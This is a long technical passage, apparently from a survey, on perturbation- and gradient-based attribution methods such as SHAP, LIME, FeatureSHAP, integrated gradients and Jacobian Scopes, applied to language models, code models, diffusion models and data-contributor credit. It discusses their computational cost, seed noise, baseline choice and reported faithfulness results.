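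Rescoring also measures something different from regenerating: how strongly the prompt supports particular words, rather than how the model's answer would differ. Suppose the model gives "Houston" a probability of 0.9, and removing a sentence lowers this to 0.6. Rescoring shows a fall of about 0.41 in the log-probability. If the model always picks its most probable token, regenerating still produces "Houston" and shows no change. The results can also differ when the model switches from "She was born in Houston" to "Her birthplace is Houston". The log-probability of the original wording falls sharply, but a good measure of similarity in meaning hardly changes.

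An analyst working with a closed model may not have this choice, because some interfaces return log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, or not at all. Molnar notes that the analyst can still record whether the most likely token changes, but this loses detail. In his example, a deletion that lowers the probability of "No" from 36 to 30 per cent goes unrecorded if "No" is still the most likely token.

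Regenerating also introduces randomness. *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that some Shapley properties can fail when the model samples its answers. For example, a sentence that has no effect on the probabilities of any answer should score zero, but the answers with and without it are separate random draws, and their difference can give it a positive or negative score. The paper's software can store and reuse each coalition's answer, which keeps the scores consistent within one explanation. But the stored answers are still random draws, so the irrelevant sentence can still get a non-zero score.

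Averaging ten answers per coalition would cut this noise to about a third, but would take a million decoding steps instead of 100,000. Fixing the decoding settings doesn't necessarily remove the noise, because language models can give different outputs even with identical inputs and settings, as *LAMP* (2025) notes. Pramanik and colleagues varied temperature and other sampling settings and report that attributions based on deletion or gradients changed markedly, while those from their own method changed by less than 1 per cent.

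### LIME's distance, linear fit and random sampling

LIME also weights each altered prompt by its distance from the original. With binary masks, this distance depends on how many units are missing, not on what they mean. Removing "not" from "Do not refund the customer" reverses the instruction and removing "the" leaves it intact, but both copies get the same weight because each lacks one word. A copy that lacks five filler words gets a lower weight than either, even if its meaning is unchanged.

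The linear fit fails when one word's effect depends on another. Suppose two words raise the score from 0 to 1 only when both are present, and all four possible copies of the prompt get equal weight. The best linear fit assigns 0.5 to each word and has a constant term of −0.25. It predicts 0.75 for the full prompt, 0.25 for each copy with one word missing and −0.25 for the copy with neither, an error of 0.25 each time. A narrower kernel improves the fit for the full prompt but worsens it for copies with more words missing. More samples don't help, because the fit already uses all four possible copies.

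Random sampling can change the ranking from one run to the next. A prompt with 20 units has 1,048,576 possible coalitions, so a run with 1,000 samples tests about one in a thousand, and another run tests a different selection. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, names this random sampling as a major cause of LIME's instability, and *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) discusses the same problem for text. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but the ranking still depends on which coalitions that seed selects.

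*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) measured a related kind of instability on language models, using an attribution method derived from LIME. It appended one token to each of ten prompts, recomputed the explanations and compared the sets of important tokens before and after using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.62 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. Two sets of five tokens with three in common would have an index of 3/7, or 0.43. These are old models and small samples. The test measures sensitivity to a changed prompt rather than variation between runs on the same prompt, although random sampling in each run may account for some of the disagreement.

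Besides being unstable, LIME has done poorly in tests of faithfulness. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested it on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They hid parts of each token's embedding according to its attribution and measured the effect on the prediction, on a scale where zero is as good as random attributions. One task required the model to complete a sentence with a word related to one much earlier in the text, such as "Tokyo" after "Japan". On this task LIME scored −0.41 with Qwen2 1.5B, worse than random, and 2.30 with Llama 3 8B. Occlusion, which hides one part of the input at a time, scored 1.01 and 4.22 with the same models. When the models continued Wikipedia biographies, occlusion beat LIME on all six.

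The paper's own method, Noiser, adds noise to one token embedding at a time and records how far the probability of the original prediction falls. It keeps the noise small enough that the prediction stays the same whichever token receives it. Noiser scored 5.16 with Llama 3 8B on the word-completion task. The comparison may favour Noiser, because both the method and the test corrupt embeddings. Noiser also requires access to the model's embeddings, which closed models don't provide.

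### MExGen's larger units and smaller deletions

MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, reduces several of these problems by staying closer to the original prompt. It first scores large units, such as sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those, which avoids testing every word in a long document.

MExGen's version of LIME, called C-LIME, removes only a few units at a time and uses five or ten altered prompts per unit. A document with 20 sentences would therefore need 100 or 200 runs at the sentence level, whereas standard LIME uses thousands in total regardless of the document's length. MExGen also includes a restricted version of SHAP, called L-SHAP, which removes only units near the one it is scoring, and a leave-one-out method, which removes each unit once.

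To test the explanations, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked units, up to 20 per cent of the text, and measured how much the output score fell. A larger area under the resulting curve means the method found units with a greater effect. They used PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP that groups tokens into spans, for comparison. The table shows four of the eight combinations of dataset and model.

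| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSUM), DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| News summaries (XSUM), Llama 3 8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail), Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Question answering (SQuAD), Llama 3 8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three MExGen methods beat PartitionSHAP on every model-dataset pair except Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail. Leave-one-out came close to the other two MExGen methods throughout, so testing combinations of units added little on these tasks.

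Larger units explain only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison on DistilBART, standard LIME used the same units as C-LIME and at least as many model runs, but C-LIME identified more influential text. This supports limiting how much text an altered prompt can lose, though the result covers only one small summarization model. MExGen also still deletes text rather than replacing it, and so does the test. If deleting a unit breaks the prompt and the model's output changes sharply as a result, that change raises the unit's attribution and also counts as confirmation in the test.

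The researchers also tried asking the model itself to rank the units, which takes much less computation. DeepSeek-V3's rankings scored 10.5 on XSUM and 13.5 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 12.7 and 14.1 for C-LIME. The gap on CNN/Daily Mail is small for a method that needs only one additional prompt.

Practitioners in the survey favoured BERTScore over log-probability by 57 to 35 per cent. They also rated C-LIME as more faithful than L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally in the automated deletion tests.

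### FeatureSHAP for code

The best unit depends on the kind of input, and source code has natural boundaries that ordinary text lacks. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureSHAP, which divides a program into its method declaration and top-level statements. If the input is a written programming request, a language model divides it into requirements. FeatureSHAP then deletes units, regenerates the output and compares the new output with the original. It compares written summaries using BERTScore and code using CodeBLEU, which accounts for syntax and data flow as well as matching text.

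FeatureSHAP is much faster and cheaper than TokenSHAP because it estimates Shapley values for larger units instead of individual tokens. For code generation, FeatureSHAP tested an average of seven coalitions per prompt, while TokenSHAP tested about 142. With GPT-4.1 nano, a FeatureSHAP explanation took about 15 seconds and cost $0.002, compared with 51 seconds and $0.015 for TokenSHAP. Seven coalitions give only a rough estimate, since exact Shapley values for a prompt with eight units would need 256.

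In their main accuracy test, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras navigating caves, and measured how much attribution it received. They kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed exactly the same. For code generation with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, FeatureSHAP gave the irrelevant sentence an average of 1.0% of the total attribution, compared with 5.4% for TokenSHAP and 16.7% for random scores. FeatureSHAP also beat TokenSHAP with the other models and in a harder test that used a requirement from another prompt instead.

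But this test favours large units. It includes only cases where adding the inserted sentence doesn't change the output. When FeatureSHAP deletes that whole sentence, it restores the original prompt, so the output is guaranteed to stay the same. TokenSHAP deletes individual words, and the fragments left behind may change the output. The test also covers only text that should score zero, so it can't show whether FeatureSHAP ranks the useful requirements correctly.

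In a survey of 37 people, mostly doctoral and master's students, the median rating for both faithfulness and usefulness was 4 out of 5. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well while overlooking the others. The language model's division of a prompt into units can also vary. Across ten runs per prompt, its most common division appeared in 86 per cent of runs on average, but in only 20 per cent for the least stable prompt. A different division changes the players in the Shapley calculation, so the scores can change even if the model being explained behaves identically. Vitale and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting whole requirements can leave an off-distribution prompt.

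### Stored likelihoods in an image generator

In *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) apply SHAP and LIME to an autoregressive model without altering any inputs. The model generates images as grids of tokens, starting with a coarse grid and adding finer ones. To classify a photograph, they convert it into 680 tokens, compute how probable these tokens are for each possible class, and choose the class that makes them most probable.

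The model runs once for each class on the intact photograph, and the analyst stores the log-probability of every token. A mask $M$ then selects which stored values to add up:

$$\ell(x\mid y,M)=\sum_i m_i\,\log p(r_i\mid r_{\text{coarser}},y).$$

Here $r_i$ is a token, $r_{\text{coarser}}$ stands for the tokens of all coarser grids, $y$ is the class, and $m_i$ is 1 if the mask includes the token and 0 otherwise. A softmax over the classes turns these sums into a probability for the correct class, which is the target score. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 masks per explanation. With 100 classes, rerunning the model for every mask would take 500,000 passes, but reusing the stored values takes only 100.

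For some target scores, this setup makes sampling unnecessary. If the score is the difference between the sums for "little blue heron" and "goose", each token adds the difference between its two stored log-probabilities, regardless of which other tokens are in the coalition. That difference is the token's exact Shapley value. The probability of one class among 100 is not additive, so SHAP and LIME still have to estimate the attributions.

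Chen and colleagues evaluated the attributions by adding or removing tokens in order of importance and tracking the probability of the correct class. A good method scores high for insertion and low for deletion. On the basic classifier, LIME scored 0.979 for insertion and 0.192 for deletion, while SHAP scored 0.853 and 0.432. After fine-tuning that strengthened the class information, LIME scored 0.939 and 0.614, and SHAP scored 0.902 and 0.746. A simpler method, which compares each token's log-probability with and without the class label, needs only two forward passes and did slightly better than both on the fine-tuned model, with 0.944 and 0.605.

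The model computed the stored values with the whole photograph available, so masking a coarse token removes its own term from the sum but not its influence on the stored probabilities of all the finer tokens. The attribution therefore leaves out any effect a token has through later tokens. The insertion and deletion tests use the same stored values, so they can't detect this omission.

The method also explains how the model classifies an existing image, not why it generated one. It doesn't apply directly to a chatbot's prompt either, because the log-probability of the answer has no separate term for each prompt word. Measuring a word's effect still requires running the model on a changed prompt.

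## SHAP and LIME on diffusion models

Chen and colleagues could reuse stored probabilities because their image generator was autoregressive. A diffusion model doesn't assign a probability to each part of an image during generation, so the analyst has to generate and score a new image for every altered prompt.

### The number of network passes

The cost of one attribution is the product of four numbers:

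$$N=C\times R\times T\times P.$$

$C$ is the number of coalitions, $R$ the number of seeds per coalition, $T$ the number of denoising steps and $P$ the number of network passes per step. $P$ is 2 for models that use classifier-free guidance, a common way of making images follow the prompt more closely, because the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it at each step. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

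Computing exact Shapley values for a 12-word prompt requires evaluating all $2^{12}$ = 4,096 subsets of its words, called coalitions. With 8 seeds per coalition, 50 steps per image and 2 passes per step, this takes 4,096 × 8 × 50 × 2 = 3,276,800 passes through the denoiser, compared with 4,096 passes for a classifier with 12 features. The diffusion total excludes the decoder and the model that scores the images, each of which runs once for each of the 32,768 images.

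Evaluating only a sample of the coalitions reduces the computation, as does using a distilled sampler, a network trained to generate an image in a few steps instead of dozens.

| Coalitions | Steps | Network passes | Cost relative to a classifier with the same coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 50 | 3,276,800 | 800 times |
| 500 | 50 | 400,000 | 800 times |
| 4,096 | 4 | 262,144 | 64 times |
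| 500 | 4 | 32,000 | 64 times |

Sampling 500 coalitions cuts the total by a factor of about eight, but it would do the same for a classifier, so the diffusion model still needs 800 times as much compute. It also adds sampling error, because it leaves seven-eighths of the coalitions untested.

The four-step sampler reduces the ratio from 800 to 64. Some distilled models also work without guidance, which halves it again. But a distilled sampler is a separate model and can respond differently from the original to the same prompt. Its attributions explain its own images, so an analyst who wants to explain the 50-step model would have to check that the two agree.

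### Seed noise

The eight seeds are there because the score depends on the starting noise as well as the prompt. Suppose the score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the analyst compares the average score with a word to the average without it. With $n$ independent seeds on each side, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}=0.05\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With eight seeds, the standard error is 0.025, which is too large to detect an effect of 0.02. Reducing it to 0.005 takes 200 seeds on each side of the comparison. If every coalition had 200 seeds, the 500-coalition run would need 10 million passes instead of 400,000.

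For each word of a 12-word prompt, the Shapley value averages 2,048 differences, so it is less noisy than leave-one-out, which uses only one. If every coalition gets its own eight seeds, the standard error of the exact Shapley value is about 0.003.

Sharing seeds also helps. The analyst starts every coalition from the same noise and compares images that have a seed in common. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores across seeds, the standard error becomes

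$$\mathrm{SE}=0.05\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/n}.$$

If the scores with and without the word have a correlation of 0.9, 20 shared seeds estimate the word's effect as precisely as 200 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, it takes 100 shared seeds to match those 200. If removing the word changes the picture so much that the scores are unrelated, sharing seeds doesn't reduce the number needed.

In the extreme case of a single shared seed, the scores are exactly repeatable if the sampler adds no further randomness, and computation falls by a factor of eight. But the attribution explains only the image that this seed produces. Another seed can give a different ranking of the same words, so repeatability is little evidence that a ranking holds for the prompt in general. Computing a separate attribution for each of several seeds shows how much the ranking depends on the seed.

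The number of seeds needed to represent a prompt depends on the model and the wording. In *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated 300 images for each of 50 user-written prompts with SDXL, Imagen and DALL-E 3. With Imagen, new images became highly similar to earlier ones after 10 to 50 seeds. With SDXL and DALL-E 3, this took 50 to 200 seeds, so eight images show only a small part of what these models can generate from one prompt. People also rated 1,500 pairs of images from the same prompt, and judged only about 20 per cent highly similar and about 10 per cent not similar at all.

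Shorter prompts can make the images vary more. Tang and colleagues measured how similar DALL-E 3's images were for each of two prompts, on a scale where 1 means most similar. Images for "a matte orange ball in the center against a pure white background" scored 0.99, while those for "orange ball against white background" scored 0.68. The second prompt leaves the ball's position open, and "orange" could mean the fruit or the colour. Coalitions with missing words are often vague in the same way, so they may need more seeds than the full prompt. With no words at all, the seed largely determines what the model draws, so SHAP's baseline is the average score of unrelated pictures.

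### Changes in layout

Removing a word can also move objects that the word doesn't describe. The text encoder computes each word's vector in context, so deleting "red" from "a red ball on a wooden table" can change the vectors for "ball" and "table". The denoising network uses these vectors at every step. A small difference in its first prediction changes the input to every later step, and the early steps determine where objects go. The two images can therefore differ in layout even when they start from the same seed.

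This makes a pixelwise difference a poor target score. Suppose the ball covers 10 per cent of the picture. If deleting "red" turns the ball blue and leaves it in place, 10 per cent of the pixels change. If the ball stays red but moves to the other side of the table, 20 per cent change, because both the area it left and the area it now covers are different. The score would be twice as high for the move as for the colour change, although "red" describes only the colour.

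Pixel differences also match human judgement poorly. Tang and colleagues showed people three images generated from one prompt and asked which of two looked more like the third. Pixel distance agreed with the majority 55 per cent of the time for SDXL and 63 per cent for Imagen, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A distance based on the features of neural networks trained to judge similarity agreed 75 per cent of the time for SDXL and 78 per cent for Imagen.

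*TokenShapley* (2025) traces a language model's output to its context by looking for exact matches between tokens. It does not extend to image generation, because finding equivalent matches between parts of images is an unsolved problem.

Some movement in the image has little effect on feature distances. It should also have little effect on CLIP's labels in the experiment on "a respected doctor at the hospital", because they describe the person rather than the person's position.

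### SMILE for image editing

Image editing is an easier case than generating an image from scratch, because the input photograph keeps much of the layout in place. *Mapping the Mind of an Instruction-based Image Editing using SMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) tested SMILE, an adaptation of LIME, on models that edit a photograph from a written instruction, such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing".

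The editor applies each shortened instruction to the same photograph. DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, extracts features from each edited image, and the target score is the distance between these features and those of the image edited with the full instruction. SMILE weights the shortened instructions using the Word Mover's Distance instead of LIME's count of missing words. This distance measures how far one text's word embeddings must move to match another's, so dropping "the" should reduce an instruction's weight less than dropping "snowing".

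Across ten photographs with 30 altered instructions each, "snowing" had the strongest influence on the edit. Dehghani and colleagues also marked the keywords in ten different instructions and used ROC-AUC to check whether SMILE ranked those keywords above the other words. The average was 0.89 for the editor InstructPix2Pix, 0.84 for Img2Img-Turbo and 0.44 for Diffusers-Inpaint, which is slightly worse than chance.

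These scores measure agreement with a person's judgment of which words should matter. If "snowing" has no effect on an editing model's output, a faithful attribution should give the word a low score, but the test would count that as a mistake. The low result for Diffusers-Inpaint may reflect this, since the researchers describe the model's performance as poor.

A separate measure, $R^2$, is the share of variation in image distance that the linear fit explains. With 64 altered copies of the snow instruction, it was 0.72 for InstructPix2Pix, 0.62 for Img2Img-Turbo and 0.13 for Diffusers-Inpaint. For InstructPix2Pix, $R^2$ fell as the number of copies rose, from 0.78 with 32 copies to 0.68 with 128 and 0.51 with 256. A seven-word instruction has only 128 subsets of words, so too few samples can't be the main reason for the poor fit. More likely, the words' effects aren't additive. For example,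 "snowing" may do little without "weather" or "make it".

SMILE also accounts for randomness only partly. It tests each image distance for significance by repeatedly shuffling values between the two images being compared, then discards distances that could be due to chance. The test uses the same two images throughout, so it doesn't show whether another seed would give the same result. Discarding the small distances may also bias the regression, since an unchanged image is evidence that the missing words had no effect.

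Dehghani and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times with 30 altered instructions. The word coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.127 for InstructPix2Pix and 0.008 for Img2Img-Turbo. They don't report whether the runs shared seeds, so the larger figure could come from the editor's randomness, the choice of altered instructions, or both.

They timed an explanation with 60 altered instructions, using SMILE and ordinary LIME on the same computer:

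| Editor | LIME | SMILE |
|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 1,013 s | 1,208 s |
| Img2Img-Turbo | 983 s | 1,222 s |
| Diffusers-Inpaint | 263 s | 277 s |

An explanation of InstructPix2Pix took 17 to 20 minutes, or about 17 seconds per altered instruction with LIME. At that rate, 500 coalitions with 8 seeds each would take about 19 hours.

Img2Img-Turbo took about as long as InstructPix2Pix even though it needs only one denoising step. Something other than denoising must have taken most of the time, at least for that model. A four-step sampler reduces the number of network passes by a known factor, but it may reduce the running time by much less.

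### DF-RISE and masking during denoising

Another way to save time is to stop after one denoising step. *Explaining Generative Diffusion Models via Visual Analysis for Interpretable Decision-Making Process* (Park, Ju and Lee, 2024) does this with DF-RISE, which adapts RISE, a method that explains classifiers by masking random parts of an image.

DF-RISE takes the half-finished latent image $R_t$ at step $t$ and sets random elements of it to zero. The denoising network $f$ processes both the masked and the intact version. If the two predictions are similar, the elements left in place get a higher score. With $K$ random masks $M_n$, the score for position $\lambda$ is

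$$S(\lambda)=\sum_{n=1}^{K}M_n(\lambda)\,s\bigl(f(R_t\odot M_n),\,f(R_t)\bigr).$$

The function $s$ is the part of a standard image-similarity index that compares structure and ignores brightness and contrast. If a mask that keeps only position A gives a similarity of 0.9, and one that keeps only B gives 0.4, then A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.4. Finally, the method rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, so the colours can't show how large the original differences were.

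With 500 masks, a map for one step takes 501 network passes, and maps for all 30 steps take 15,030. Guidance would double both figures. Park and colleagues don't report how many masks they used or how long a map took. DF-RISE takes less compute than scoring finished images because it doesn't have to finish an image for every mask.

The map shows which parts of a noisy image the network relies on for its prediction at one step, along the path that one seed produced. It doesn't score the prompt words. For "an astronaut riding a horse on mars", the early maps highlighted the heads of the astronaut and the horse, and later ones spread outwards. Park and colleagues conclude that the model builds the main structure first and then the details.

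However, the early maps may be misleading. At the start, every element of the latent image is random noise with a variance of about 1. Setting half of the elements to zero halves the average variance, but the network was trained on latents with the full amount of noise at that step. The masked latent is therefore off-distribution, and a change in the prediction may result from the wrong noise level.

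To test DF-RISE, Park and colleagues generated images from 1,000 captions, deleted or inserted pixels in order of importance, and measured the distance from the original image. A good map should produce a large distance for deletion and a small one for insertion. (The caption of their results table reverses these directions, but the table's arrows and the measure itself fit this reading.) DF-RISE scored 0.804 for deletion and 0.593 for insertion, compared with 0.655 and 0.641 for random perturbation. LIME scored 0.595 and 0.693, worse than random on both tests.

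LIME may do poorly here because it scores superpixels, so its map depends on first dividing the picture into sensible regions, and an image that is still mostly noise has few visible regions. The test is also weak because it measures distance with FID, which is designed to compare large sets of images rather than two individual pictures. When the researchers tried FID as the similarity function inside DF-RISE, it didn't produce a usable map.

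The same paper adapts Grad-CAM to denoising networks as DF-CAM. *Attribution Methods for Explainability of Predictive and Deep Generative Diffusion Models* (Yadeta, 2025) reports that DiffuSAGE, which uses gradients to score prompt tokens, gets better insertion and deletion scores than either method.

### Credit for training data

The Shapley formula can also divide credit among the contributors to a model's training data. The players are then artists, brands or hospitals instead of prompt words. The target score is usually a property of the whole model, such as the average aesthetic rating of its images. A high value for an artist means their paintings raised that average. It doesn't show that any particular image was based on their work.

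Removing a player takes far more compute here. The direct way to find out what a model would be like without an artist's paintings is to retrain it without them. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* that training a diffusion model can take hundreds of GPU days, and that generating 50,000 images to measure its quality takes about five more. At 100 GPU days each, retraining for 600 coalitions would take 60,000 GPU days.

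Lin and colleagues reduce this by removing some of the network's parameters and briefly fine-tuning the smaller model on each coalition's data. Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, avoid training for each coalition altogether. They keep the model trained on all the data and generate images only from the prompts that belong to the coalition. If $\pi_S(y)$ is the share of prompt $y$ in the coalition's data and $p_\theta(x\mid y)$ is the full model's distribution of images for that prompt, the coalition's score is

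$$\hat v(S)=\mathcal F\Bigl(\sum_{y\in S}\pi_S(y)\,p_\theta(x\mid y)\Bigr),$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the property of interest.

Suppose three artists supplied 60, 30 and 10 paintings. For the coalition of the first and third artists, six-sevenths of the prompts name the first and one-seventh name the third. If their images have average aesthetic ratings of 6 and 4, the coalition scores about 5.7. This calculation leaves out the second artist's paintings, but the model that generated the images was still trained on them. If the model learned something about colour from them that improved its images in the other two styles, the second artist gets no credit for it.

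The method therefore assumes that leaving out some contributors would barely change the images for everyone else's prompts. Formally, the full model and a model trained only on the coalition's data generate images from the same prompt and noise, and the typical distance between the images' features must be at most $\varepsilon$. If a feature change of size 1 can alter the score by at most $L$, the error in the coalition's score is at most $L\varepsilon$. This assumption is more plausible when the contributors' data only fine-tuned an existing model, and least plausible for small coalitions and models trained from scratch, because a model trained on a few images may generate poor pictures even for the prompts it has seen.

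Lu and colleagues tested the shortcut on 100 coalitions in each of three datasets. The table below gives the root-mean-square error as a share of the range of scores. The last column shows the error from repeating the training with another seed, which is the best any shortcut could be expected to achieve.

| Dataset and contributors | Minutes per coalition with training | Minutes with SurrogateSHAP | Error of SurrogateSHAP | Error of repeated training |
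|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20, 20 labellers | 234 | 11 | 0.071 | 0.053 |
| ArtBench, 258 artists | 129 | 11 | 0.124 | 0.082 |
| Fashion products, 100 brands | 105 | 35 | 0.265 | 0.116 |

On CIFAR-20, the shortcut is 22 times as fast as retraining and nearly as accurate. On fashion products, it is only three times as fast and has more than twice the error. Generating images takes up most of the remaining time, so the shortcut does not remove the computation needed for the denoising steps.

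SurrogateSHAP also needs fewer coalitions than KernelSHAP when contributors interact. It fits decision trees, which can represent interactions, to the scores of 600 to 800 coalitions and then calculates the trees' exact Shapley values. In artificial games with ten players and 512 coalitions, its error was 0.010, compared with 0.085 for KernelSHAP.

The resulting attributions only partly predicted how models trained on half of the contributors would perform. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.80 for one measure of image quality on CIFAR-20 and 0.51 for another. It was 0.39 for aesthetic ratings on ArtBench, where leave-one-out had no predictive value. The method also requires prompts that identify the contributor, for example by an artist's name, and many images collected from the web don't have such prompts.

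Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on skin images from ten hospitals. Two classifiers then rated the generated images for the patient's sex and for melanoma. Their outputs had a correlation of 0.21, although ideally there would be none. SurrogateSHAP attributed most of this correlation to one hospital's images. Many of them contained body hair, which is more common in male patients and whose dark colour resembles that of melanoma. When the researchers retrained the model without that hospital's data, the correlation fell to 0.0005.

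## Integrated gradients on token embeddings

Integrated gradients requires a baseline, but not the hundreds of altered prompts that SHAP and LIME use. For a photograph, the usual baseline is a black picture, which is a valid image, as is every dimmed version of the photograph between that baseline and the original.

Text has no counterpart to the black picture used as a baseline for images. A language model looks up each token in a fixed table of embeddings, so a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive only 100,000 different vectors at this stage, and in most models none of them represents the absence of a word.

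### Stand-ins for a missing token

Sundararajan and colleagues used the zero vector as the baseline, which is simple but isn't in the embedding table. The baseline can also be built from the embedding of the padding token, which is added to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Models normally ignore padded positions, so they may have learned little about what this token means. In Qwen models, the same token also marks the end of a text, so a baseline made of it would repeat the end-of-text marker at every position.

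Using the average of all the embeddings as the baseline keeps whatever words have in common, so the attribution measures how a word differs from a typical one. This average usually doesn't match any word. The mask embedding is another possible baseline. It is a trained vector in models such as BERT, which learn by filling in blanks, but ordinary autoregressive models have no mask token.

The choice of baseline can change how tokens rank even in a simple model. Suppose a prompt has two tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, $a=2$ and $b=4$, and the target score is $f(a,b)=3a+2b=14$. Because $f$ is linear, each token's attribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline. The baseline values in this table are invented.

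| Baseline | Value for both tokens | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Padding | −4 | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Mask | 2.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The first token ranks first with the padding baseline and second with the others, and its attribution is negative with the mask baseline. Every row satisfies completeness, because the model's score at the baseline changes along with the attributions. An analyst therefore can't use completeness to choose a baseline.

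A baseline can also hide a token's contribution, because a token that equals its baseline always scores zero. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies integrated gradients inside the layers of BERT to measure how much each incoming token vector contributes to each outgoing one. It uses either zero or the receiving token's own vector as the baseline for every token. The second choice shows what the context adds to a token, but it makes the token's contribution to itself zero, so *LIG* has to estimate that contribution separately.

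Suzuki and colleagues also checked whether combining the attributions through a layer's attention and feed-forward parts agreed with an attribution for the whole layer. On 1,700 sentences, the baseline chosen for the attention part affected this agreement much more than the one chosen for the feed-forward part. The test measures internal consistency, so it doesn't show which baseline is more faithful to the model.

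### Between the baseline and the word

A better baseline improves only the start of the path, and the points between it and the real prompt still aren't token embeddings. The midpoint between the zero vector and the embedding of "dog" is the "dog" vector at half its length, and the midpoint between the mask embedding and "dog" is the average of the two. Neither is in the embedding table. All the tokens move at once, so the model receives a whole prompt of such vectors. With 20 evenly spaced points ending at the real prompt, 19 of the gradients come from inputs unlike anything in training. Points between two latent vectors of a VAE are less of a problem, because the decoder usually turns them into some picture.

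Two earlier fixes change the integration path. Sanyal and Ren's discretised integrated gradients, from 2021, uses a path whose intermediate points lie close to the embeddings of real words, though the words at a given point may still not form a sensible sentence. Enguehard's sequential integrated gradients, from 2023, changes one word's embedding at a time and keeps the rest of the sentence intact. Nguyen points out that a different path gives different scores.

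The sequential version stays closer to normal text but gives up completeness for the sentence as a whole. Each word's path starts with that word at the baseline and ends at the full sentence, so the attributions of the word's coordinates add up to exactly the difference in score between the two. Leave-one-out with the same baseline measures the same difference using two runs of the model and no gradients.

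For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), replacing either number with 0 lowers the minimum from 1 to 0. The sequential version therefore gives each number a score of 1, and the scores sum to 2, although the function rises by only 1 from baseline to input. Like leave-one-out, it can also give too little credit, scoring two sentences zero when both state the same fact.

### Large gradients near the zero baseline

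Even if off-distribution inputs are unavoidable, they would do little harm if their gradients were small. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, found the reverse. They compared integrated gradients with simpler methods that use only the gradient at the real prompt. Their influence score for token $t$ is

$$\mathrm{Influence}_t=\lVert v^{T}J_t\rVert_2,\qquad J_t=\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}.$$

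Here $x_t$ is the token's embedding, $y$ is the model's final hidden vector, and $v$ is a direction in the space of $y$. The model computes the next-token probabilities from $y$. The score is the largest change in $y$ along $v$ that a small edit of fixed size to the embedding could cause. One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens.

The choice of $v$ determines what the score measures. For Semantic Scope, $v$ is the output vector of one chosen token, so the score is the size of the gradient of that token's logit. For Fisher Scope, $v$ is the direction in which a small change to $y$ most alters the whole predicted distribution. For Temperature Scope, $v$ is the direction of $y$, and the score measures an input token's effect on how sharply peaked the prediction is. The last two don't require a target token.

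In one example, Llama 3.2 1B continued a text with "liberal", and Semantic Scope attributed this mainly to the token "Columbia". Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave so much attribution to the first few tokens that "Columbia" hardly stood out. To find out why, Liu and colleagues plotted the size of each token's gradient at several points on the path.

About 1 per cent of the way from the baseline to the real prompt, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, and they declined roughly exponentially after those. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the attention sink at the start of the text. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The pattern approached that of Semantic Scope only near the real prompt.

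A few large gradients can outweigh all the others. Suppose the first token has a gradient of 100 at the first of 20 points and 1 at the other 19. "Columbia" has a gradient of 1 at the first point and 4 at the rest. The averages are 5.95 for the first token and 3.85 for "Columbia". If their embeddings are equally long, the first token ranks higher, although "Columbia" has the larger gradient at 19 of the 20 points.

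Normalization probably contributes to the large gradients. Llama models rescale each token's vector to a standard size before the first attention layer, so a much shorter vector with the same direction can give that layer almost the same input. The same small sideways change rotates a short vector more than a long one, so the gradient grows as the vector shrinks, until a small constant in the rescaling formula limits the effect.

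Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on six small models and two tasks, with 1,000 passages for each task. The tasks were LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage from clues spread through it, and translation from German to English. The researchers replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zero vectors and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The table shows their combined measure of this fall, for which larger values are better, in four of the twelve settings.

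| Model and task | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | Semantic Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, LAMBADA | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B, LAMBADA | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.06 | 1.20 |

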